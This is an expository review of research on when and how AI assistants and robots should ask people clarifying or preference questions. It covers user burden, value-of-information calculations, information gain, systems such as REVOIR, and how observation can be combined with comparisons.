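The experiment probably makes comparisons look worse than they need to be. There are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs among $m$ options, so 18 options make 153 pairs. If a person ranks the options consistently, a learner can sort all 18 with about 54 well-chosen comparisons, or find the best one with 17. At 44 seconds per comparison, sorting would take about 40 minutes, which is still too long for these participants, but finding the best option would take about 12 minutes, which might be acceptable.

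Shankar and colleagues asked about every pair because people's preferences may not form a consistent ranking. Their example is someone who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it might startle them. I don't think this example requires asking about every pair, because the person could still rank the four combinations consistently, with fast and talkative at the top and fast and silent at the bottom.

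The experiment also doesn't show that free descriptions give the learner equally good information. The descriptions ranged from 4 to 226 words, and a language model turned them into rules for the robot. The participants and three occupational therapists generally approved of these rules, but nobody compared them with rules from the other two methods. The questionnaire was the quickest method. Its main drawback is that a designer has to write new questions whenever the robot learns to do something new.

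### The answer with the fewest clicks isn't always the easiest

A comparison takes one click and a demonstration takes many actions, so it's natural to assume that comparisons are easier. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, tested this with 144 people. Half of them worked on landing a simulated spacecraft and half on captioning photographs. Each person gave four kinds of feedback:

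- a demonstration, by flying the spacecraft or typing a caption
- a thumbs-up or thumbs-down
- a comparison of two flights or two captions
- a critique, by marking the best part of a flight or the parts of a photograph that justified a caption.

In both tasks, people rated critiques as the most frustrating and mentally demanding kind of feedback, and took longest to give them. In the spacecraft task, they also took longer to give comparisons than demonstrations or thumbs, and felt less confident in their answers. Overall, they liked demonstrations best in that task, but for captions they liked thumbs best and demonstrations came third.

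The popularity of demonstrations is a little surprising, because giving one involves far more possible responses than picking one of two clips. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people don't consider all of these possibilities. The range of options that makes a demonstration informative to the learner may therefore add very little to the person's effort. But this spacecraft had only four controls, and a demonstration would be much harder with a complicated robot or for someone who can't use a keyboard.

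Mental effort is also hard to measure. Besides asking people how hard they were working, Koppol and colleagues had them press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, assuming that people react more slowly when their minds are busy. In the captioning task, people reacted fastest during critiques, which they had rated the hardest. This may be because critiques took so long that people had more time to watch the circle. The researchers didn't test whether the more tiring kinds of feedback produced worse answers, so it is unclear how much a learner loses by tiring people out.

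### Asking about features or about examples

A booking assistant could ask about a feature ("do you mind a stopover?") or about particular flights ("this one or that one?"). In *When and How to Ask*, Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026) showed 328 people eight scripted conversations with a recommendation system and had them pick the reply they preferred. When the user in the conversation had only a vague idea what they wanted, participants mostly preferred questions about features. As the user's wishes became more specific, participants gradually shifted towards questions about particular items, which eventually became the more popular choice.

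Of the participants, 21% said questions about features were effective in all situations, 54% said in most, and 25% said in only a few. For questions about items, the figures were 25%, 59% and 16%. Xia and colleagues conclude that neither kind is enough by itself. That is probably right, but at least three quarters of participants thought each kind was effective in most or all situations, so an assistant that used only one would still do fairly well.

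These participants chose questions for an imaginary user, so the results show which questions seemed sensible rather than which were easiest to answer. The order probably also depends on how well people know the subject. The shopper who had never heard of lug depth, for example, might need to see a few boots first.

### Constant questions

Even easy questions can be annoying if there are too many of them. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people teach simple concepts to a humanoid robot called Simon by arranging paper shapes. A "house", for instance, was any pink triangle on top of any square. The person put two shapes in front of Simon and said whether they made a house.

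Each person taught four versions of the robot. One never asked questions. The other three differed only in when they asked the person to swap one of the shapes for another. One asked after every example, one only when the latest example had been uninformative or few informative examples remained, and one only when the person invited questions.

Without questions, only 6 of the 24 people taught the concept exactly, because it was hard to keep track of which of the 552 possible arrangements they had covered. All three versions that asked questions learned significantly better, but they did not differ significantly from each other, so asking constantly had no measurable benefit over asking less often.

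Constant questions made people feel less in control. On a scale from 1 (the person had complete control) to 7 (the robot did), the version that asked constantly scored 4.46, significantly higher than any other version. Some people complained about being bombarded with questions or having only a minor role, but one person found this version "really easy because I didn't have to think".

On average, people still enjoyed all three questioning versions more than the silent one. When they had to choose between the two versions that asked less often, two thirds preferred the one that waited for an invitation. But with that version, people had to remember to invite questions, and some forgot. Metz and colleagues similarly argue that answering a question is quicker and easier than volunteering feedback, because a person who volunteers it also has to watch for the right moment.

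The ratings are hard to interpret because everyone taught the silent robot first and each version of the robot always came with the same concept. People may have been rating their own inexperience or the difficulty of the concept. The questions didn't save time, because people kept teaching the questioning robots after the robots had learned the concept.

The participants had also come to teach a robot and had nothing else to do. The experiment therefore can't show how much a question disrupts someone who is busy. A traveller who gets a message about seat preferences during a meeting may need only three seconds to answer, but much longer to get back to what they were doing.

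### What people stop checking

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) studied how clarifying questions affect what people do with an AI assistant's reply. Each of the 180 participants had three everyday tasks, such as choosing an apartment, buying a car or planning a night in New York. Half got the assistant's reply straight away, and the other half first answered two clarifying questions.

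Each task had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a matter of taste. In the New York task, the hotel room had to cost less than $360, including compulsory fees but not tax. The assistant could ask whether the person preferred a quiet hotel with more character or a livelier one in the centre. It asked about two of the three parts and followed the person's answers, then picked one of the two options at random for the remaining part.

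The researchers had prepared all the replies in advance, and two of the three that each person saw broke one of the requirements. For example, the assistant might recommend a quiet hotel at $339 plus a compulsory $45 fee. The hotel is the kind the person asked for, but the total of $384 exceeds their budget. People could accept a reply unchanged or say which parts they wanted to change.

| | No questions | After two questions |
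|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the reply | 81 s | 55 s |
| Average time deciding what to change | 81 s | 60 s |
| Replies accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Replies with an error accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| "The assistant understood what mattered to me" (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

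After being asked questions, people accepted more of the correct replies and more of the wrong ones, by similar amounts. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them, so people seem to have become more accepting in general rather than worse at telling good replies from bad ones. They were also more satisfied with the assistant, although their general trust in it didn't differ significantly.

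People also accepted the reply more often when the error was in a part that a question had covered (60%) than when it was in the other part (43%), and they identified the error less often (23% against 37%). Someone who has just told the assistant that they want a quiet hotel, and then sees one, may feel that the hotel is settled and not add up the price.

But the questions also made the replies more personal, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. People who had answered questions got hotels and apartments that suited their tastes better, which is a good reason to accept a reply and perhaps to read it less critically. People asked for a change based on personal taste after 19% of replies in the group with no questions and 11% in the group with questions. Researchers could separate the effects by adding one group that answers the questions but gets a random reply, and another that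 gets a reply personalised using a survey from the week before.

The combined effect is what matters to someone using such an assistant, since real assistants normally use the answers they get. It's less clear how large the effect would be outside the experiment. The participants were making imaginary decisions, so they had less reason to check than someone about to pay for the hotel. But the researchers had told them to check each reply against the requirements, which stayed on the screen throughout.

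Factual errors may be even easier to miss. In a pilot study with 21 people, six found a broken requirement but only one found a factual error, which people could detect only by looking at the assistant's sources. The main experiment therefore left out factual errors.

The participants thought the questions took little extra effort, rating it 2.8 out of 7 on average before the researchers told them about the errors. Zheng and colleagues didn't count the time people spent answering, so people may not have saved time overall, even though their review was shorter. The researchers suggest that an assistant should check its reply more carefully in the parts it has asked about. This seems sensible, since the assistant has a record of its questions and could add up the hotel's price itself.

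### Telling an assistant something, or having it guess

Some questions are quick to answer but ask for something private. Some students, for instance, won't want to tell a company's chatbot that they need financial aid. They can refuse to answer, but refusing may reveal the same thing if only people with something to hide refuse. An assistant can often avoid the problem by asking what a person needs instead of why they need it. For example, "Would you like a seat near the toilets?" is less intrusive than a question about the traveller's health.

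Observing people takes less work from them than asking. Metz and colleagues note that people can give implicit feedback with little or no conscious effort, so it suits long sessions. But a system has to monitor people to get this feedback, and most ways of interpreting behaviour more accurately require more monitoring. The system might have to record a traveller's searches and track where they looked to find out which flights they saw and whether they noticed the layover. It might also have to read their calendar to tell whether a trip was for work or a holiday, which the traveller could answer in one word.

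People also can't choose which conclusions a system draws from their behaviour. Suppose 1% of an airline's customers are travelling for medical treatment. Of these, 80% make short monthly trips to the same city, and so do 2% of everyone else. Among 10,000 customers, 80 patients and 198 other people would fit this pattern. An assistant that treated all 278 as patients would be wrong about 71% of them. It would be right about the other 29%, which could be worse for them, because it would be acting on something they had chosen not to tell it.

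If the assistant asks a question, the traveller at least knows what it is trying to find out. If it silently infers that they don't mind long layovers, they may see only flights with long layovers and assume that no others were available. The clarifying-question experiment gives some idea of how often people put up with wrong guesses. When it asked no questions, the assistant guessed the person's taste in three parts of each task, with two options for each. If people had a preference every time, at least one guess should have been wrong in seven out of eight replies. Yet people asked for a change based on taste in only 19% of replies. Some presumably didn't care much, but others may not have realised that there was another option.

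A person who does notice a wrong guess still has to undo it. Suppose a traveller's employer made them take the cheap flight on ten work trips, and the assistant concluded that they care mainly about price. With the same numbers as in the earlier flight example, each booking multiplies the odds in favour of price by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. After ten bookings, the odds are

$$e^{20} \approx 485 \text{ million to one}.$$

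If the traveller now says, "I care more about time", and the assistant gives this the same weight as a booking, the odds fall only to about 66 million to one. The traveller would have to repeat it nine more times to bring the odds back to even.

The traveller's statement should count for much more than one booking, because it shows that the assistant misread the other ten. To act on it, the assistant needs a record of which bookings led to its conclusion, so that it can stop treating them as free choices. The traveller also needs a way to see that conclusion, ideally in plain words such as "you prefer cheap flights, based on ten work trips". Checking such conclusions takes time and effort, so even an assistant that never asks questions leaves the person some work.

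## When is a question worth asking?

A question is worth asking if the learner expects the answer to improve its decision enough to outweigh the burden on the person who answers. The expected improvement, before subtracting that burden, is called the *value of information*. Ronald Howard showed how to calculate it in *Information Value Theory* (1966), using the example of a company that is bidding for a contract and could pay to learn its rivals' lowest bid.

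The learner has to estimate this value before it knows the answer. It goes through the answers the person might give, works out the best action after each one, and averages over how likely the answers are:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[r(a) \mid y] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[r(a)]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $y$ is a possible answer, and $r(a)$ is how much the person values action $a$. The second term is the value the learner can expect if it acts now. If the same action is best after every possible answer, the two terms are equal and the question is worth nothing.

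### Three flights

Suppose the learner believes with probability 0.7 that a traveller cares mainly about price, and otherwise mainly about time. It can book one of three flights:

| Flight | Value if price matters | Value if time matters | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and slow | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Fast and expensive | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| A compromise | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the learner acts now, it should book the cheap flight, which is worth 7 on average. If it could get a perfectly reliable answer first, it would always book the right flight, worth 10. The answer is therefore worth 3, and the learner should ask if the burden on the traveller is less than that.

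Now suppose the traveller's answer is right only 90% of the time. They say "price" 66% of the time, and the learner books the cheap flight. Otherwise they say "time", and it books the fast one. It books the right flight 90% of the time, for an average of 9, so the answer is worth 2.

If the answer is right only 70% of the time, "price" still leads to the cheap flight. But after "time", the learner's belief falls to exactly 0.5. Either extreme flight is then worth 5, so it should book the compromise. The average is

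$$0.49 \times 10 + 0.42 \times 6 = 7.42,$$

where 0.49 is the chance that price matters and the traveller says so, and 0.42 is the chance that they say "time". The answer is worth 0.42. Without the compromise flight it would be worth nothing, because the learner could do no better than book the cheap flight whatever the traveller said. Even with the compromise available, an answer that is right less than about 61% of the time is worthless for the same reason.

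### Booking first and correcting later

Asking isn't the only way to find out that a booking would be wrong. Suppose the learner books the cheap flight straight away, and the traveller can switch to the right one at a cost of 1. Then acting first is worth

$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (10 - 1) = 9.7.$$

Asking a question that costs 0.5 is worth 9.5 if the answer is perfect. The learner should book first instead, because a correction is needed only 30% of the time and so costs 0.3 on average, while the question costs 0.5 every time. If the booking is final, booking first is worth only 7, so the learner should ask.

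This comparison assumes that the traveller notices every wrong booking. In this example, acting first beats asking only if the traveller catches more than about 93% of the mistakes. The experiment on clarifying questions suggested that people often accept an assistant's wrong guesses, so an assistant should rely on corrections only when its mistakes are easy to see.

All these calculations also start from the learner's own belief, which may be wrong. Suppose it is 97% sure that price matters when the evidence justifies only 70%. A perfect answer then seems worth 0.3, less than the 0.5 lost by asking, so the learner books the cheap flight without asking and gets 7 on average instead of 9.5. The assistant that misread ten work trips and reached odds of 485 million to one would never ask. A learner can't use the value of information to discover that it is overconfident, because it calculates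 that value from the same belief.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The traveller in this example has asked for a flight, but an assistant that volunteers help also has to consider whether the person wants any. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, describes LookOut, a system that read a person's email and could open their calendar and fill in an appointment. LookOut estimated the probability that the person wanted this, then compared the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing.

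Suppose an assistant sees an email inviting the traveller to a meeting in Washington. Booking a flight is worth 10 if they want to go and −10 if they don't. A question costs 1, and the assistant follows the answer. If $p$ is the probability that they want to go, the expected values are

$$\text{act: } 20p - 10, \qquad \text{ask: } 10p - 1, \qquad \text{do nothing: } 0.$$

The assistant should do nothing if $p$ is below 0.1, ask if it is between 0.1 and 0.9, and book the flight if it is above 0.9. If the traveller is in a meeting and the penalty for asking is 3, the range for asking shrinks to between 0.3 and 0.7. With a penalty of 5 or more, asking is never better than both alternatives. The assistant should therefore ask a busy person fewer questions, make fewer offers of help they probably don't want, and act on its own judgement more often.

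### A simple threshold

Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, give a rule that needs only three numbers. They study an assistant that remembers a user's preferences for weeks and sometimes reads a statement that contradicts its records. The user may have changed their mind, or an attacker may have planted the statement in a document. The assistant should ask when

$$e > \kappa + \varepsilon,$$

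where $e$ is the chance that its best guess is wrong, $\kappa$ is the cost of the question as a share of the cost of a mistake, and $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the answer is wrong.

The rule matches the flight example when answers are 90% reliable. The learner's chance of error without asking is 0.3 and the answer's error rate is 0.1, a difference of 0.2. The loss from a wrong booking is 10, so the question is worth asking if the loss from asking it is less than 2. But when answers are 70% reliable, a learner using this rule would never ask, even though the answer is worth 0.42. The rule assumes only two possible actions, so it leaves out the compromise flight.

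The proof also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, that the answer is equally likely to be wrong whichever explanation is true, and that the two explanations start out equally likely. The first assumption seems doubtful for this assistant, because ignoring a real change of mind is annoying, but believing an attacker could be dangerous. Hossain and colleagues add that the theorem provides no evidence about how accurate people's answers are in practice.

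The assistant they built uses a different rule. It has six ways to handle a new statement, one of which is to ask the user. It asks when its uncertainty about which to choose exceeds a fixed threshold, which they set so that it would ask at most once in twelve interactions. This limits how often the user has to answer, but it ignores how serious a particular mistake would be.

### Information that changes no decision

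Many other systems choose questions by *expected information gain*, which is how much the answer is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty, whether or not it changes the decision. Researchers usually measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and something the learner is sure of has none. If the learner is 70% sure that price matters, it has about 0.88 bits of uncertainty, and a perfect answer would remove all of it.

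Suppose the learner could instead ask whether the traveller prefers a window or an aisle seat, and starts with even odds on each. The answer would remove one bit of uncertainty, but it couldn't improve the booking if the airline assigns seats at random. A learner that maximises information gain would ask about the seat, although that answer is worth 0 and the answer about price is worth 3.

Information gain also ignores how much is at stake. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on two guessing games. Correctly identifying an animal was worth 1, and correctly diagnosing a disease was worth 10. If a question raises the chance of a correct guess by five percentage points, it is worth 0.05 in the first game and 0.5 in the second. If each question carries a penalty of 0.1, only the medical question is worth asking. A system that asks until it is, say,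 90% confident would treat the two games alike.

Information gain is the value of information for a learner whose only goal is to be confident of the truth, so it suits a learner that doesn't yet know what decisions it will face. For example, when someone first sets up a travel assistant, it may be worth asking about seats, since other airlines let passengers choose them.

### Questions people can't answer

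Some early methods for choosing comparisons had a different problem. They used *volume removal*, which means picking the question guaranteed to remove the most probability from the candidate reward functions, whichever answer the person gives. An answer that the learner expects with probability $P$ removes $1 - P$ of the total, so the guaranteed amount is largest when the learner thinks both answers are equally likely.

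The learner may expect two answers to be equally likely because it is uncertain about what the person wants, or because it expects the person to find the options equally good and answer at random. Volume removal doesn't distinguish between these cases. In the extreme case, the learner shows the traveller two identical flights. It expects each answer with probability 0.5, so the question gets the highest possible score. But the traveller can only guess, and the answer removes the same share of probability from every reward function, so the learner's beliefs don't change.

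Bıyık and colleagues pointed out this flaw in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) and proposed using information gain instead. One way to write it is

$$\text{information gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_r\big[H(\text{answer} \mid r)\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy. The first term is how unsure the learner is about the answer. The second is how unsure it would still be if it knew the person's reward function $r$, so it measures how hard the person finds the choice.

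Suppose the learner thinks a traveller is equally likely to care about price or time, and each kind of traveller picks the flight that suits them 88% of the time. If the question offers a cheap flight and a fast one, the first term is 1 bit and the second is about 0.53, so the learner gains about 0.47 bits from the answer. If the two flights are identical, both terms are 1 bit and the learner gains nothing. Volume removal gives both questions the same score.

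Under information gain, a question counts as easy if the response model predicts a reliable answer. This doesn't help if the learner misjudges what the person understands. A hiker who has never heard of lug depth can't say which of two depths they want, however different the boots are.

### When to ask during a task

A question can also be worth more at one moment than another. Suppose a robot is pushing a cup across a table towards one of two possible places, both straight ahead. Knowing which one the person wants would not change the robot's next push. Once the paths diverge, the same answer could prevent a mistake.

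In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) built a robot that decides at each step whether to ask a person to compare two actions, such as moving left or right. For each possible question, it estimates how much better its next action would be after each answer. It asks the most valuable question if that question's value exceeds a threshold. In a driving simulation, the method scored higher and asked fewer questions than two alternatives, one that asked at random and one that asked when the learner was uncertain.

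To keep the calculation manageable, the robot makes two false assumptions. It optimistically values each action as if it will know the right goal from then on, and pessimistically assumes that it will never ask another question. Myers and colleagues argue that these errors may partly cancel out, because the robot will probably ask when the possible goals start to require different actions. They chose the threshold for asking to produce a suitable number of questions, so it doesn't measure how much a question burdens the person.

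### Estimating the value with a language model

Robots can compare a fixed list of goals and actions, but chatbots have no such list because people can ask them for almost anything. Dong and colleagues therefore had a language model assign a probability to each thing the user might want, suggest questions, predict the user's answers, and estimate how each answer would change those probabilities. To keep the number of possible answers small, the model asks only yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. It stops when no question is useful enough to justify asking.

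Dong and colleagues compared their method with several others, including asking until the model reached a certain confidence. Across their tasks, which included booking flights and shopping, the method equalled or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. They call it parameter-free because nobody has to tune a confidence threshold, but somebody still has to decide how much a correct answer is worth and how heavily to penalise each question, as the researchers did in these experiments.

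*REVOIR*, a system that Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, extends this approach to open-ended questions and to users who can correct a wrong answer. One ambiguous request in their tests was "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" The user might mean the 1947 film, the 1994 remake or one of the television versions. REVOIR handles a request like this roughly as follows:

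1. A language model lists five things the user might mean. It scores how well each one fits the conversation, and REVOIR turns the scores into probabilities.
2. The model drafts an answer and scores it against each possible meaning. The average of these scores, weighted by probability, is the value of giving that answer now, minus any cost of reading it.
3. The model writes five possible clarifying questions. For each question and each meaning, it simulates the user's reply, updates the probabilities, and drafts and scores a new answer. The weighted average of these scores, minus the cost of the question and the reply, is the value of asking.
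4. If the user can correct a wrong answer, REVOIR also simulates the corrections and adds their expected benefit to the value of answering now. It takes the chance of a correction to be one minus the probability of the most likely meaning. If it gives the 1947 film 60%, for example, it assumes a 40% chance that the user will correct it.
5. REVOIR asks the best question if asking has the higher value, and otherwise answers. It repeats these steps after each reply.

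In these tests, the penalty for each message depended on its length. Users had a budget for how many words they were willing to read and another for how many they were willing to write. A message within the budget carried no penalty, and the penalty rose to 1 at twice the budget. A user could therefore answer any number of short questions without penalty, although repeated interruptions are a large part of what makes questions annoying.

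### What REVOIR gained

The first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 questions, each with several possible meanings. Another language model played the user and knew which meaning was intended. An automated step then scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The table gives results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The two methods that used budgets had 200 words to read and 100 to write.

| Method | Questions, if the first answer is final | Score | Questions and corrections, if the user can correct | Score |
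|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Let the model reason about whether to ask | 3.8 | 0.54 | 5.1 | 0.57 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 0.52 | 11.9 | 0.54 |
| Information gain minus cost | 5.3 | 0.54 | 6.9 | 0.58 |
| REVOIR | 4.0 | 0.54 | 3.1 | 0.56 |

A model given the right answer to rephrase scored only 0.62, so REVOIR closed about two fifths of the gap between answering directly and that score. Several methods had nearly the same score as REVOIR, so its main advantage here was that it asked fewer questions. With two larger models, REVOIR also scored highest among the methods compared when users could correct it.

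REVOIR should ask fewer questions when users can correct its answers, and it did, asking roughly half as many at all seven budgets tested. The total number of questions and corrections fell at six budgets and rose slightly at the smallest. The method based on information gain asked about as many questions as it had without corrections, and received corrections as well.

The second test, ADAPT, used household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences like "use non-dairy milk". Without examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied about 50% of these preferences, roughly the same as a system that always asked, but it asked one eleventh as many questions. With such examples, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, compared with 44% for a system trained to ask questions on this task, and asked about a fifth as many questions.

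Knowing what people tend to want can replace many questions. With the examples, REVOIR asked less than the system that always asked but did about six points better. The examples probably explain much of the difference, since the two did about equally well without them.

### Where the estimates can go wrong

REVOIR looks only one question ahead. Suppose a company needs one taxi if two employees land at the same terminal and two taxis if they don't. Each employee is equally likely to land at either of two terminals. Learning where one of them lands leaves the chance that they share a terminal at 50%, so REVOIR would assign each question a value of zero, even though the two answers together determine how many taxis are needed. Asking whether they land at the same terminal would avoid this problem, but REVOIR won't always find a question that combines the two.

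The tests also relied on simulated users. To check them, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people read 89 of the conversations and say whether the final answer would have satisfied them. People agreed with the simulated user in 72 cases. But when the simulated user rejected an answer, people agreed in only 8 of 18 cases. Six of the other ten answers looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users might therefore leave more mistakes uncorrected than REVOIR predicts, in which case it would overestimate the value of answering first.

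Some people also won't take a question seriously. In one test, the simulated user dismissed 20% of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess", which REVOIR did not account for. REVOIR still kept most of its advantage. This is encouraging, but a careless reply is easier to handle than a confident wrong one, because the model can detect that it contains no information.

Another result shows how much the choice depends on the available actions. One model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored higher by answering directly than with any of the methods that asked questions, often by covering several meanings at once. For the Santa question, it listed actors from the 1947 film, the remake and three television versions. Like the compromise flight, such an answer serves every kind of user fairly well. However, the scoring didn't penalise length, and someone who wanted one name might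 find the list tiresome.

### Questions that help only a minority

A question can be worthless to most people and very valuable to a few. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study this with a simple model. Each user has $n$ yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes. Users differ from their group on each preference with probability $p$. The learner asks about $k$ preferences and guesses the rest. If it guesses $B$ of them wrong, the user's satisfaction is

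$$U = n - k - B,$$

so a question costs as much as one wrong guess.

Suppose there are ten preferences, the groups are the same size, and $p$ is 0.1. With no questions, the learner gets half of the preferences right and satisfaction averages 5. One question raises this to about 7.4, because it usually reveals the user's group and so most of their other preferences. A second question adds too little to be worth asking, and the average falls to about 6.6. If $p$ is 0.4, people differ so much from their group that even one question lowers the average, from 5 to about 4.7.

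Suppose 90% of users belong to one group and $p$ is again 0.1. The learner can guess, without asking, that everyone has the majority's tastes, or it can ask one question and follow the answer.

| | Majority user | Minority user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |
| One question | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

A learner that maximises average satisfaction won't ask, and will serve minority users very badly. Being asked would benefit those users several times more than it would inconvenience them. But the learner can't yet identify them, so for every user who needs the question, nine others have to answer it too.

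Whether a learner should ask people for their preferences depends partly on how much its designer cares about the worst-served users. Park and colleagues tested this on data from 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. The learner had to predict which two each person liked best, and each question counted as 0.3 of a wrong guess. Four questions gave the highest average satisfaction, but the best number rose to nine and then to all ten as the researchers put more weight on people with low satisfaction.

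Park and colleagues show, however, that as the designer gives more weight to equality, the best number of questions can rise at first and then fall. In the theoretical model, asking about every preference leaves everyone equally satisfied, but with a satisfaction of zero, because the burden of answering cancels out the benefit. The model also assumes that the learner has the correct frequency of each kind of taste and that everyone finds questions equally burdensome. Neither assumption is likely to hold in practice.

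### When one action suits every possibility

Sometimes a learner can decide whether to ask without using any probabilities. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose that it should act whenever one action is acceptable under every preference the person might have. Suppose a learner is helping some friends choose an apartment, and they haven't said whether they prefer a balcony or a second bathroom. If one apartment is acceptable either way, the learner doesn't need to ask. It should ask only if there is an acceptable apartment for each possible preference but no single apartment is acceptable under all of them.

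If no apartment meets a user's requirements, asking whether they want a balcony won't help. The learner should instead suggest the smallest change that would make the request possible, such as adding $50 to the budget. Li and colleagues call this *relaxing* a constraint.

When "acceptable" means "best", the rule for acting agrees with the value of information, because an answer that can't change the best action has no value. The rule for asking is stricter, since it ignores probabilities, the effort of asking and the harm from a mistake. A learner that was 99.9% sure that the traveller wanted the cheap flight would still have to ask, even if the traveller could switch flights for free. If "acceptable" means "good enough", the compromise flight might qualify and the learner could book it without asking, even when a quick question would lead to a much better flight. The criterion is therefore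 most useful when the learner has no reliable probabilities, or when a mistake would do great harm.

Li and colleagues tested AI models on 4,320 paired tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same kind of uncertainty or constraint, but only one required the model to ask or to suggest a change. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of tasks and got both tasks right in 85.6% of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 came in tasks where it should simply have acted. Anthropic's Claude-5-Sonnet likewise made 468 of its 551 errors in such tasks.

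Some of these errors seem to come from how the researchers requested the answer. In a further test with 540 pairs, Li and colleagues spelled out what each kind of response had to contain. GPT-6 Astra then made both decisions correctly in 98.3% of pairs, up from 76.7%, although the underlying problems were the same.

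## How can a system combine observation with questions?

A system needs an initial estimate of a person's preferences before it can work out which questions are worth asking. It can form that estimate by observing their behaviour, then ask about whatever the behaviour left unclear. If a traveller has paid extra for direct flights on their last six holidays, asking whether they mind layovers would probably be unnecessary, but their bookings may not show whether they would take a train.

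### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

Palan (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, points out that good demonstrations are hard to get in robotics and that learning from comparisons alone is inefficient. Ibarz and colleagues combined the two in 2018, using deep learning on Atari games, but their approach needs a lot of data, which is difficult to collect from people controlling a physical robot.

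Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, developed Palan's method, DemPref, further. It needs only a few demonstrations and answers because it assumes a simple kind of reward function. The designer lists the features that might matter. For a robot arm reaching for a goal, these are its distance from the goal, its height above the table and its distance from an obstacle. The reward of a run $\xi$ is a weighted sum of its features $\Phi(\xi)$,

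$$R(\xi) = \omega \cdot \Phi(\xi),$$

so the robot only has to learn the weights $\omega$:

1. The person demonstrates the task, for example by steering the robot.
2. The robot forms a first belief, in which weights that give the demonstration a high reward become more likely.
3. The robot picks a comparison by information gain minus the burden of answering, shows the person the two runs, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule.
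4. It repeats step 3 until no question is worth asking.

The belief in step 2 is

$$b_0(\omega) \propto \exp\big(\beta_D \, \omega \cdot \Phi(\xi_D)\big) \, P(\omega),$$

where $\xi_D$ is the demonstration, $P(\omega)$ is the belief before it, and $\beta_D$ is how reliable the robot takes demonstrations to be. In most of the experiments $\beta_D$ was 0.02, while the equivalent number for answers was 1.

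This formula leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which accounts for everything else the person could have done. This makes the calculation easier, but the robot then treats a demonstration as evidence even when the person had no alternative, like the traveller whose booking tool showed only one flight. The low $\beta_D$ limits this error. With the values from that example, the booking would multiply the odds that price matters by about 1.04, compared with 7.4 if $\beta_D$ were 1.

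### Why watch before asking?

Suppose a traveller cares about either price or time and prefers either a window or an aisle seat, and all four combinations are equally likely. Their past bookings show whether price or time matters but not which seat they like. A learner that reads the bookings first will ask about the seat and then know both preferences. A learner that asks first has no reason to favour either question. If it asks about price and time, the bookings will only repeat the answer, and it won't know which seat the traveller likes.

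Bıyık and colleagues give a general proof that watching a demonstration before asking questions yields at least as much information, on average, as asking first, because the robot can tailor its questions to a demonstration it has already seen but can't tailor the demonstration to the answers. The argument is convincing for a single question but seems less secure for several, because the robot chooses each question without planning ahead, and a robot that asked first could happen to choose a better set.

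*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* reports simulations of four tasks in which the robot learned consistently but only slightly better when the demonstration came before the questions. Having a demonstration at all mattered much more than when it came, especially when the robot had asked only a few questions. The proof also covers only demonstrations that the robot cannot influence. If it could request a demonstration of a particular situation, the best order would depend on how informative and how burdensome each request was.

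### When the robot should stop

The robot stops asking when the information it expects from the best question is less than the burden of answering it, with both measured in bits. In the earlier example of a learner with even odds on price and time, the first comparison between a cheap and a fast flight should reveal about 0.47 bits. If the traveller picks the cheap flight, a second comparison of the same kind should reveal 0.21 bits, and after two cheap picks a third should reveal only 0.04. If the burden of each question is 0.1 bits, the learner stops after two matching answers. If the answers conflict, it returns to even odds and asks again.

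Somebody still has to express the time and patience a question takes as a number of bits, such as 0.1. In tests with 100 simulated users, the rule stopped close to the best point. But the researchers had chosen that number by looking at when learning levelled off for other simulated users, so the tests mainly show that the rule works once somebody has found a sensible number. Like any rule based on information gain, it also doesn't account for whether an answer would change the robot's decision.

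### What a demonstration saved

In simulations, one demonstration replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons. A robot given one demonstration and 10 comparisons learned the weights as well as one given only comparisons, which needed 30 in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft landing task and 20 in a robot arm task. The simulations chose comparisons by volume removal, which can pick uninformative ones, so a demonstration may replace fewer comparisons when they are better chosen.

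More demonstrations didn't always help. The robot arm learned more slowly from three than from one. Bıyık and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce on this task, and several poor ones make the robot more confident in the wrong weights.

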